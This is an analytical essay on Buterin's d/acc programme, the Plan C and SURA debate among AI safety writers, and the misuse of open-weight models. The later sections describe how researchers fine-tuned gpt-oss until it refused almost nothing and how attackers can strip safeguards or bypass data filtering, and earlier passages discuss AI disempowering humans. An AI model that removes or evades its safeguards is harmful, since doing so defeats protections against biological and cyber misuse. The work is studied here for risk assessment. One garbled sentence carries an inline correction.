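# Vitalik Buterin's d/acc: decentralization, defence and the misuse of open AI models

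## What d/acc proposes and which views it rejects

d/acc is a programme for steering technology, AI included, that Vitalik Buterin proposed in November 2023. Its supporters want technology to advance quickly, with priority for tools that protect people and tools that spread power. Buterin is best known for creating Ethereum at the age of 19. Ethereum is the second most valuable blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep jointly without a central operator. By 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, his influence reached well beyond cryptocurrency.

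Buterin set out d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay of about 10,000 words written partly in response to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. A month earlier, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) had called technology the only perpetual source of growth and growth the source of everything good. He held that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and called deaths that a suppressed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". A similar movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, was also gaining followers, who want technological progress, including AI, to go as fast as possible. A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, had introduced e/acc in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*.

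Ten days before Buterin published, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI took him back within days, after employees threatened to leave en masse. The company had designed the board as a check on reckless development. Buterin saw the board as a handful of unaccountable people acting on secret information, and he complained that far too many plans to save the world relied on a group like that.

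### Speed, direction and the exception for AI

Buterin begins by agreeing with Andreessen about the value of technological progress. On a chart of life expectancy over the past century, the world wars appear as dips, but the gains from food, sanitation and medicine are much larger. Delaying such progress by a decade leads to an enormous number of deaths. For the same reason, he thinks American drug regulators are far too cautious.

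Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about whether markets will pick the right technologies on their own. He grants that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes, but argues that this happens only because people decide to fix it. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap after decades of research that governments and companies paid for because the public was concerned about the climate. He therefore argues that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed.

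This pattern of harm and repair depends on people surviving the harm, and Buterin is unsure that they would survive harm from AI. He regards AI as a new kind of mind, and compares its arrival to humans surpassing monkeys or to the origin of multicellular life. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would leave some pockets of civilization to rebuild from, but a hostile superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, might leave none. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5 to 10% on average, though he also calls the scenario speculative. He also worries that people under a benign superintelligence might live comfortably but decide nothing, like pets, and that AI could make a dictatorship permanent.

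### What the "d" stands for

In 2023 Buterin let the "d" in d/acc stand for defence, decentralization, democracy and "differential". His 2025 follow-up, *d/acc: one year later*, combines them in the phrase "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

The "differential" part of d/acc is the oldest. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, restates a principle he first published in 2002, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Even if people will eventually build everything that can be built, the order matters, because it helps to have the vaccine before the engineered virus. Buterin credits this principle and describes d/acc as a version of it that gives more weight to liberal and democratic values. In 2023 he wrote a lot about speeding up protective technologies and little about slowing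 down dangerous ones, which critics who expect superintelligence soon quickly noticed.

"Defensive" refers to the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to protect, given the available technology. "Decentralized" adds the condition that protection should work without giving more power to a central authority. "Democratic" covers tools that groups use to reach decisions, such as pol.is, software that finds statements on which opposing camps agree. Pol.is doesn't protect against attackers, and Buterin admits that he is somewhat forcing such tools into the category of defence.

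His chart of defensive technologies separates the world of atoms from the world of bits. Among atoms he distinguishes large things from small ones.

- **Physical defence.** His preferred example is infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, because he expects that breakdown to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. Starlink, the satellite internet service, kept Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion.
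- **Biological defence.** Air filters in buildings slow the spread of any airborne virus, including one that nobody has identified yet.
- **Cyber defence.** Here reasonable people can readily agree on who the attacker is, as when someone breaks into a wallet. With a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique, a person can show that she is a citizen of some country without revealing which citizen.
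- **Information defence.** Here people disagree about who is attacking whom, as they do over misinformation. Community Notes, which attaches corrections to posts on Twitter (now X), favours notes that users across the political spectrum approve over notes that are merely popular.

Sorting technologies into defensive and offensive ones is hard. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) pointed out that many nuclear powers describe their arsenals as defensive, that a country can kill people by withholding a vaccine, and that most technologies have both uses. Buterin had anticipated some of this, arguing that the word "freedom" also has unclear boundaries and people still use it to good effect. That reply works for air filters, which are hard to turn against anyone, but less well for a general-purpose AI model, whose skill at finding software flaws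 helps both the people who patch them and the people who exploit them.

Nielsen also asked who would pay for safety. Markets supply too little of it because it is largely a public good, which benefits everyone regardless of who pays. He noted that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin conceded in 2025 that the problem is worse for d/acc than for most programmes, because developers who avoid creating a central point of control also give up many of the usual ways of making money. Most leading projects in the fields d/acc covers, including vaccines, were still proprietary. He proposed new mechanisms for funding open projects, which he presented as experiments.

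### Why Buterin ties defence to freedom

Buterin wants better defences for a political reason as well as for safety. He expects easy attack to lead to a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest, whereas easy defence lets small, loosely organized communities survive without a powerful protector. His main example is Switzerland, which is protected by mountains, leaves a lot of power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He also cites Zomia, the Southeast Asian highlands where, according to the political scientist James C. Scott, peoples long lived beyond the reach of states. His example of terrain that favours attack is the open Eurasian steppe.

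A smaller dispute over Gitcoin, a platform through which the Ethereum community funds shared projects, also led Buterin toward this view. Gitcoin had paid large sums to some Twitter influencers whom part of the community disliked. Buterin proposed letting donors pay to reduce a project's share, and many people hated the idea. He concluded that dispersed groups are much better at rewarding than at punishing, and that their attempts to punish tend to become mob justice. Defensive technology reduces the need to punish. Secure computers give governments less reason to invade privacy in pursuit of hackers, and quick vaccines give them less reason to police infected people.

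The Gitcoin argument seems to me-free of geography, and it is the sturdier of the two.

[Correction to the sentence above, which came out garbled: it should read "The Gitcoin argument does not depend on geography, and it is the sturdier of the two."]

Switzerland and Zomia are weaker evidence. Buterin chose cases that fit his argument, but Afghanistan is also mountainous and hard to conquer, and the Taliban rule it. He also credits Switzerland's success partly to political skill. The best counterexample is the feudal castle, which was an excellent defence but also secured the lord's hold on the peasants around it. Buterin himself wrote in 2025 that he did not mean this kind of defence. Easy defence protects whoever controls the defences, so d/acc needs decentralization as a separate requirement. Unlike most technology, a mountain range also cannot be copied or carried into an attack. The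 examples support the modest claim that easy defence gives free communities a chance of lasting.

### Three rival views

In 2025 Buterin explained d/acc by dropping one element at a time and describing the philosophy that remained.

Without its concern for defence, d/acc would be a decentralized e/acc. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue for acceleration by treating a civilization as an adapting organism. They apply the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. A civilization that runs many competing experiments should therefore adapt faster than one that follows a central plan. They argue that regulators see only part of what is happening, work from crude models and try to suppress the variety on which adaptation depends. If the people at the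 top become corrupt, nothing below them corrects them. Andreessen adds Friedrich Hayek's point that the relevant knowledge lies with people at the edges of an economy, where planners can't get it.

Buterin accepts that dispersing technology may prevent one faction from ruling the world. But he argues that if the technology favours attack, people will live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering protection and then staying in charge for good. He also thinks dispersal does not address the danger that AIs will disempower humans altogether. Beff Jezos and bayeslord profess no particular allegiance to biological life, so their disagreement with him about this danger is as much over values as facts. Fisher's theorem cannot settle that disagreement, because a population can grow fitter by replacing its present members.

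Defence without decentralization means central control, and Bostrom describes an extreme version of it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilization that finds it. Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If even one person in a million would use it regardless of punishment, deterrence would fail, and only stopping people beforehand would work. In Bostrom's scenario, everyone therefore wears a "freedom tag", a collar of cameras and microphones. Software interprets the feed and passes anything suspicious to officers, who can send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. But it would take years to build, so a society that waited for the black ball to appear might be too late.

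Bostrom does not recommend the scheme. He warns that it could shield despots from rebellion, and he does not judge whether its benefits outweigh its dangers. Buterin objects that central authorities are often the source of the risk. He cites Covid, noting that research funded by major governments may have started the pandemic and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. These are good reasons to distrust central bodies, but they do not answer Bostrom's hard case, in which a single undeterred person is enough to cause catastrophe. Nielsen makes a similar objection, that d/acc is a good start but leaves the main problem unsolved if there are "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways to wreck a civilization. The disagreement depends on whether such recipes exist, which Bostrom calls an open question.

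Dropping acceleration from d/acc leaves a decentralized world that defends itself by slowing technology. The best argument for this view is that a society that declines a technology can change its mind later, while one that adopts a ruinous technology may not get the chance. As Bostrom puts it, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." Nielsen, though uneasy about slowing technology in general, also observes that people are rather good at abandoning dangerous technologies even when these are profitable, and have given up asbestos, CFCs and DDT.

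Buterin answers that delay means giving up huge benefits and that, short of totalitarianism, restraint is unstable, because whoever cheats while plausibly denying it gets ahead. He accepts that restraint has worked in some cases, such as nuclear non-proliferation, but not that it can work forever. His argument counts against a general halt, which Bostrom also rejects, but much less against a narrow and temporary one. Buterin later sketched a halt of this kind for AI hardware.

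### Open models and the problem of recall

The aim of spreading power is a reason to publish AI models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. When a company keeps the weights on its own servers, users send it requests, and the company can refuse a request, close an account, fix a fault or switch the model off. With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it privately and modify it. Open-source AI, in the stricter sense, also requires enough code and information about the training data for outsiders to study the model and rebuild it. Many models that people call open source have only open weights.

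The weights matter most for misuse, and no one can recall them once they are released. Downloaded copies work without further contact with the developer, so they still work even if the developer later finds a dangerous ability and deletes the original file or releases a safer version. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, but users can weaken or remove the refusals by training it further on new examples (fine-tuning). Buterin calls the need for this extra training a "speed-bump".

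He nonetheless has reasons to favour openness. Balvi, a pandemic-defence fund he helped to create, requires the projects it supports to be open source. In *My techno-optimism* he wondered whether the public might accept a ban on the most advanced AI research if governments also required every permitted model to be open. Such a requirement would weaken the profit motive and make access more equal. Publishing a model's weights directly helps decentralization by stopping a few companies or states from monopolizing the model. But it also removes the point at which anyone could stop misuse, so it helps defence only if defenders gain more from the model than attackers do.

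### Tools first, then merger

For AI itself, Buterin prefers that machines extend human thought and people stay involved in the decisions, starting with the tools they use. He would rather see image software in which the artist and the AI revise a picture together than generators that take one instruction and do the rest alone, as many do. He tried an early version of such software in Photoshop and liked it. He also mentions the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal to split an AI system into separate parts that interpret the world, make plans and carry them out, with people giving feedback in between. He argues that if humans weigh in at every step, developers have less reason to hand high-level planning to the machine, and it has fewer chances to do something nobody wanted.

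Buterin does not expect tools to be enough. He thinks that unless a world government could watch every small group with a few graphics processors, someone will eventually build a superintelligence, and people working by hand could not keep up with it. He therefore wants people and computers to be more closely connected, first through virtual reality and wristbands that read muscle signals, then through brain-computer interfaces, which could cut communication time from seconds to milliseconds. The furthest steps would be biological enhancement and perhaps uploading minds to computers. Buterin concedes that these steps may be irreversible, may favour the powerful and would involve reading and writing people's minds. Because of these risks, he would like a security-minded open-source movement to lead the work.

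Nielsen doubts that openness would help much. His browser is open source, but in practice he is stuck with what its makers give him, because few people have the skill and resources to change it. This dependence would matter more as more of a person's mind came to depend on technology.

Buterin's view of competition raises another difficulty for coupling humans with machines. He dismisses the Star Trek future, in which ordinary humans command far cleverer computers, because he thinks civilizations that let the computers decide would outperform it. A human coupled to a machine would face the same pressure to let the machine decide for as long as the human half was slower. Nielsen thinks Buterin overstates this pressure, since computers have long played chess far better than people, yet people still compete for the world championship. But chess organizers can bar computers from a tournament,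 and no one has that authority over a market or a war.

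## Who should hold powerful AI

Buterin's distrust of small groups with secret plans comes from his view of what has kept rulers in check until now. In *My techno-optimism* he illustrates this view with the Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away." The ruler of a large empire cannot watch everyone and must rely on local officials who carry out his orders loosely, so some places always keep some freedom. Buterin admits that a distant emperor also leaves room for local bullies, but distance and limited attention restrict the harm a bad emperor can do.

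Modern transport made distance less of a limit on the concentration of power in the twentieth century, and Buterin regards the totalitarian empires of the 1940s as partly a result. He expects AI to remove another limit, the human attention needed to monitor people, because software can interpret what surveillance collects. Some governments already let a protest go ahead and then quietly pursue the people who attended. When he wrote, OpenAI was serving over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he feared that a political elite of 500, or even a board of five, could similarly rule a country. The comparison is loose because a dictator's subjects, unlike OpenAI's customers, may not want what they are given, though surveillance does not need their cooperation.

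The last limit is that soldiers and officials can refuse. Buterin credits such people with preventing nuclear wars, letting the Berlin Wall open and saving lives during the Holocaust. He also quotes a pseudonymous writer, 0xAlpha, who observes that a leader with human soldiers must give them a reason to fight, and that even Hitler spent years persuading the Germans. A dictator with a robot army would not need to persuade soldiers, and could get drunk at ten in the evening and invade a neighbour before midnight. If his opponents also had no remote place to regroup, his regime might last forever.

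Soldiers have obeyed many terrible orders, so their ability to refuse was never a strong check, but Buterin's argument only requires that it worked at a few decisive moments. His claim about permanence is more doubtful. It assumes that the regime's opponents, at home and abroad, have no comparable AI, so it depends on who holds the technology.

In 2023 Buterin asked people whether they would rather give someone a monopoly on a technology too dangerous for everyone to use freely or delay it by ten years. He ran the poll on three platforms and with three candidates for the monopolist, and was surprised that delay won overwhelmingly every time. People who answer his polls are not a representative sample of the public, and many of them probably share his suspicion of authority, but their preference for delay did not depend on which monopolist he named.

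Buterin had a similar worry about military technology. He saw the good in Americans using it to help defend Ukraine, but general enthusiasm for it seemed to him to require faith that the dominant power would be on the right side of most future conflicts.

### Why a small lead may not stay small

Buterin doubts that having many powerful AIs in rival hands would prevent a monopoly, because they might not stay evenly matched. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that whether they do depends on how AI improves. If every AI's power grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay fixed, but if growth is faster than exponential, a slight lead widens. The worst case is a sudden jump, such as an algorithmic discovery or a hundredfold increase in computing power, which whoever gets there first uses to make all the other discoveries before anyone else.

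A made-up example shows how quickly the second case can become extreme. Suppose each of two developers' capability grows at a rate equal to its square, so doubling capability quadruples the speed of improvement. A developer that starts at level *a* reaches *a* / (1 − *a* × *t*) at time *t*. The leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1.0.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
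| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

If growth had been exponential at a shared rate, the ratio would have stayed at 1.1. Under the formula, the leader reaches infinity shortly after time 0.9. No real technology will do that, so the example illustrates the mechanism but can't be used to predict dates.

The follower, however, always reaches each level about 0.09 time units after the leader. A lag measured in months is therefore a poor measure of the difference in power. In a reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, the forum user StanislavKrym calculated such a lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that the Chinese lab Moonshot released on October 23, 2026. It scored 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. An American model had first exceeded that score on April 23, six months earlier. A six-month lag may be a modest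 disadvantage or a hopeless one, depending on how fast the leaders are improving by then.

Publishing a model's weights, a seemingly natural remedy for monopoly, helps followers only if it shortens their delay. In the example, if the leader published each model 0.05 time units after building it and the follower could use it at once, the ratio at time 0.9 would fall from 11 to about 6.5. If the release came more than 0.09 units late, the follower would already have built everything in it. Time spent finding processors or adapting the model adds to the delay, and two groups with identical weights are still unequal if one can run a hundred times as many copies. Open release can keep rivals roughly level when progress is steady, but it would need to be nearly immediate in the fast scenario that most worries Buterin.

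### Plan C

Some people who expect that fast scenario want the most careful developers to have the lead. In *Against SURA* (October 31, 2026), the essayist Scott Alexander defends this position as a fallback. He takes plans from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI and compares strategies for surviving it, and sorts them into two broad kinds.

Plan A is a global pause on AI development, hopefully for decades. People would use the time to work on alignment (making AI pursue what humans want), on raising human intelligence, or on making the pause permanent. Plan C applies if the world fails to get the pause. The companies that take alignment seriously, which Alexander calls "alignment-pilled", stop together near the threshold of superintelligence. They stop that late because alignment research is worth more when they can do it with AIs on the brink of superintelligence. They then "burn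 the lead" by using their joint lead over the next company for this research, and release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned just before the others overtake them.

They use up time, so Plan C gives them less than a large lead in capability might suggest. In the example, a leader that stopped at time 0.9 would be eleven times as capable as its follower, but the follower would catch up in only 0.09 time units.

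Alexander calls the plan dangerous and says the companies would have to get many subtle points right, but he finds it hard to think of a better one if no pause arrives in time. Until about 2023, he writes, people in AI safety thought a global pause (Plan A) was unlikely and prepared for Plan C. ChatGPT then alerted the public and made Plan A look more promising. He supports working for Plan A, but thinks opinion has shifted so far towards it that newcomers mistake Plan C for an accelerationist plot.

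He criticizes an attitude he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". By his definition, its supporters believe that careful companies must stop even if others keep racing, that careful employees should quit even if they work on alignment at the best companies, and that a careful country should restrict AI whatever its rivals do. He objects that they have no plan for what happens if the race continues. Plan C requires careful companies to be far ahead, with strong alignment teams and the will to stop when the time comes. SURA would take those companies out of the race and make their researchers quit, which he thinks would improve the odds of a pause only slightly, if at all.

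### Would stopping alone help?

Two replies appeared within days. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts what he considers Alexander's best point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes come through Plan C. But he disagrees about what this means for individuals. He argues that an industry-wide exodus of careful people might ruin Plan C, but a few more resignations and public warnings might well help it, because they also put pressure on the companies that stay in the race. He places the burden of proof on anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone, and thinks they need a very good reason to continue.

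In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause and admitted as much deep in his post. In Irving's version, a leading lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs and perhaps smaller capability experiments. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If nobody follows, it resumes training. The lab can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It can adjust the terms later if others join.

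This greatly weakens Alexander's objection, since the lab keeps its people and loses only the months it spent waiting. Irving also disputes that companies would find it easier to promise to pause only if others do too. To keep such a promise, a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals are complying, and companies rarely act on such evidence. His own proposal has a similar weakness, because the lab must decide when the lack of a response is clear enough to end its pause.

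How much those months would matter depends on the size of the lead, and estimates differ because people measure different leads. The forum user CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is in effect following Plan C, and that it will probably be able to give up less than a month of its lead over the nearest competitor, another American company. Abu Baker, looking at the gap with China, thinks the American labs could pause together for a month without risking their position. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants a pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations.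 He would resume only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

Plan C therefore works better the more companies take part. One company may be weeks ahead of its competitors, while the leading American companies together may be about six months ahead. If the Chinese labs also joined, there would be no competitors left to stay ahead of, and Plan C would become Plan A.

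### Buterin's reply

Buterin (2026) published his answer, *Contra Scott on SURA*, on November 28 and said he had only medium confidence in it. Alexander has been one of his heroes since he was a teenager, and Buterin draws on Alexander's older essays to argue against the new one.

Alexander's *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* distinguishes symmetric from asymmetric weapons. Symmetric weapons, such as violence and emotional rhetoric, work equally well for good and bad people. Logical debate is asymmetric because, under good conditions, it favours whoever is right. People who fight only with symmetric weapons can win only by coincidence. Buterin connects this with the Golden Rule and Kant, as advice to act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. He adds that both sides in an ordinary conflict may have good reason to think they are right, so crushing an opponent in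 the name of justice becomes hard to distinguish from selfishness.

A technological lead is a symmetric weapon, since it works equally well for whoever has it. Buterin compares Plan C with a nationalistic tweet by the American entrepreneur Suhail. He finds Alexander's version wise and well-meant and the tweet domineering, but thinks both make the same argument in practice: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good ones, so we must build it first. He attributes both to a shift from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking among AI intellectuals in the San Francisco Bay Area. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports his contrast between earlier technologists, who built open-source software and internet protocols that anyone could use without permission, and people now, who argue about which companies, countries or elites should be in control.

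He also expects Plan C to go wrong when several labs follow it at once. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he argues that each lab that considers itself the safe one may see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat. The pressure to stay ahead would then encourage labs to be secretive and to trust fewer and fewer others. Even a successful leader might share little of the gains from AI. Buterin notes that the big labs' plans for redistributing them concentrate on their own countries, and that people elsewhere would have no enforceable claim. EconoTimes also says his version of Plan C includes a push for a worldwide halt once the safe lab is ahead. Alexander's definition has no such step, since his Plan C begins after attempts at a global halt have failed.

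Buterin presents SURA as one option for people who consider frontier work too dangerous, alongside leaving quietly or moving to purely beneficial work. He doesn't insist that everyone who is worried resign in public.

### Can Plan C be anyone's plan?

Alexander answered on Twitter that he prefers bargaining too. His first choice is a pause by everyone and his second is a pause among the careful companies, though he accepts that the companies might fail to agree on one. But he rejects asking the better side to surrender once bargaining has failed. He supports the Democrats as the lesser evil in a vicious political system, would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, and doesn't think a country should scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He also stays on Twitter, which he hates, because he doesn't want to leave it to worse people.

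Ben Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes this reply and offers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government stopped the cartels, it would be unlikely to reward the citizens. In his last example, a safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitors.

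Pace points out that Alexander's comparisons leave out a danger of Plan C, which ends with the careful companies releasing the dangerous thing themselves. Ukraine's army does not threaten to destroy Ukraine, and nuclear weapons can deter without anyone firing them. But Pace's Mexican example includes a government strong enough to stop both groups, while Alexander's fallback is for a world where nobody has that power. The doomsday company is a fairer test. Whether its staff should leave depends on how likely their device is to go off compared with the one their competitor would otherwise finish first.

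Buterin's appeal to the Golden Rule does not settle that comparison. It shows that Plan C fails as a general rule among labs that distrust one another, because they would all race while each waited for the others to prove trustworthy. If the labs did trust one another, they could all pause and would not need to race. A great deal therefore depends on whether outsiders can recognize a careful lab. The first stage of the plan makes this harder, because a lab that rushes ahead so that it can stop later looks exactly like any other lab rushing ahead.

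None of this refutes the plan for a lab that really is more careful and ahead, but it gives such a lab a reason to doubt itself, since its competitors are likely to feel just as sure of their own good intentions. Buterin's older argument about central power applies even if only one lab follows Plan C and its alignment research succeeds. A superintelligence that faithfully obeys its owners would remove the limits that limited attention and other people's disobedience place on their power, just as it would for an emperor. Alexander can reply that if the careful lab drops out, somebody less careful gets the same power, possibly along with an AI that obeys nobody. The 2023 polls don't help settle this, because they offered respondents a ten-year delay, and Plan C is for people who have failed to get one.

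### Open-weights labs and distillation

Buterin sympathizes with labs that publish their weights, many of them Chinese, because he wants to avoid a single winner. He thinks that people who expect AI to be "only" as important as the Industrial Revolution will naturally want all of humanity to share it. In the nineteenth century, countries outside Europe that had not industrialized had to face opponents that had. According to EconoTimes, he argues that public weights reduce the closed labs' advantage and give more people access to defensive tools, and that nobody should put all open-weights labs under one label.

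Buterin also has trouble taking seriously the term "distillation attackers", which critics apply to some of these labs. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It lets a follower learn from a closed model without having its weights, so a company that sells access to its best model is also, to some extent, teaching its competitors. This directly harms Plan C, because each week cut from the followers' delay leaves a week less for alignment research, but anyone who fears a monopoly more than a hurried release would welcome the shorter delay.

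Distillation can help followers catch up only with models that leaders let outsiders use. During the final pause of Plan C, the leaders would keep their strongest models to themselves, so followers would have little new to distil. Distillation is therefore more useful for keeping up with commercial products than for preventing a last-minute monopoly on superintelligence, which is the outcome Buterin's argument about leads gives most reason to fear.

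The closed labs' lead also has a defensive use. In early December, American security agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Discussing this call in *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz warned that AI will gain abilities nobody has planned for, and that some could be terrifying if closed American models did not have a large lead. While only a few companies have a new ability, they can warn the people who need to prepare for it. Once anyone can download a model with that ability, attackers have it too, and defenders have only the protections they put in place before then.

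## Can defence keep up with the misuse of open models?

Attackers can keep trying until they succeed once, so defenders have to stop every serious attempt. Once a model's weights are public, no company can spot the attempts or close the attacker's account, and the attacker can modify the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Defences also take years to install, and they have to work even where people care little about them. The case against release is strongest in biology, where a single successful attack could start a pandemic.

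In July 2026 this became a dispute within the AI industry. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions that Microsoft published. The signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models to detect and rehearse attacks. They add that a few closed models would be single points of failure that intruders can breach and outsiders cannot inspect.

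Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never asked for a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop terrorists, who are unlikely to operate through legitimate American businesses. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass mandatory safety tests before release, and he accepts that this would work only if China took part. He rejects the letter's assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, because a capable model might let someone weaponize a pandemic virus quickly, while defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of Covid vaccines.

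Both sides have money at stake. Closed labs benefit from scrutiny of open models, and critics such as the Trump adviser David Sacks warn of rules that entrench the largest companies, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported. Several of the letter's signatories sell the chips and cloud services on which people run open models. The letter's argument is stronger for software than for biology. A company can use a model to find flaws in its own code and fix them the same day. Knowledge about viruses is harder to turn into protection, because someone still has to do physical work such as installing air filters in schools.

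### How easily the safeguards come off

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes a skilled attacker who has millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, while keeping its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology, web browsing and hacking exercises.

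The retrained gpt-oss beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss was also still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concluded that the model fell short of High in both biology and cybersecurity.

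The safeguards failed almost completely, and the release looked acceptable because the model was not very dangerous. That reassurance will not last long. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 OpenAI had rated its closed GPT-5.5 High in biology, and Anthropic had added protections to Claude Opus 4.8 because it could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons. If open models trail closed ones by about half a year, comparable abilities will soon be available without the protections, or already are.

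Wallace and colleagues also took into account that gpt-oss added little, because other open models were nearly as good. This reasoning is sensible for one release but works poorly over a series of them, because every developer can point to the others' last models and many small additions can add up to a large one.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small models of 6.9 billion parameters after removing text about dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. A keyword list flagged documents for removal, and in one version a classifier then kept those it judged harmless. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the main training documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training and did not measurably harm unrelated abilities. The filtered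 models resisted 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of the kind of text the team had removed, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps.

But O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use the information removed from their training data when it was supplied in the prompt, as a search tool would do. None of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information this way. Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on its biological performance.

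*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns that a lower benchmark score does not prove that such safeguards have removed a dangerous ability, and recommends also testing models after hostile fine-tuning. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) evaluated 32 models, including open ones from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but ran the open models in their default configurations. Its results therefore describe the models that ordinary users download, which may behave very differently after a determined attacker modifies them.

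### How much a model helps a novice

Test scores are weak evidence of whether a person can carry out the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question, by Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The trial is therefore a fair stand-in for a test of an open model of that date. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

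Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the comparison has little statistical power. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Many experts had predicted a larger effect, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

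Computer-based tests are less reassuring. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it across eight sets of biology problems. Knowledge is therefore becoming easier to acquire much faster than manual skill is. This gap protects against complete beginners for now, but much less against people who already have the skill and lack only some of the knowledge. The laboratory trial did not test such people, and its models are more than a year old.

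### Buterin's layers of biodefence

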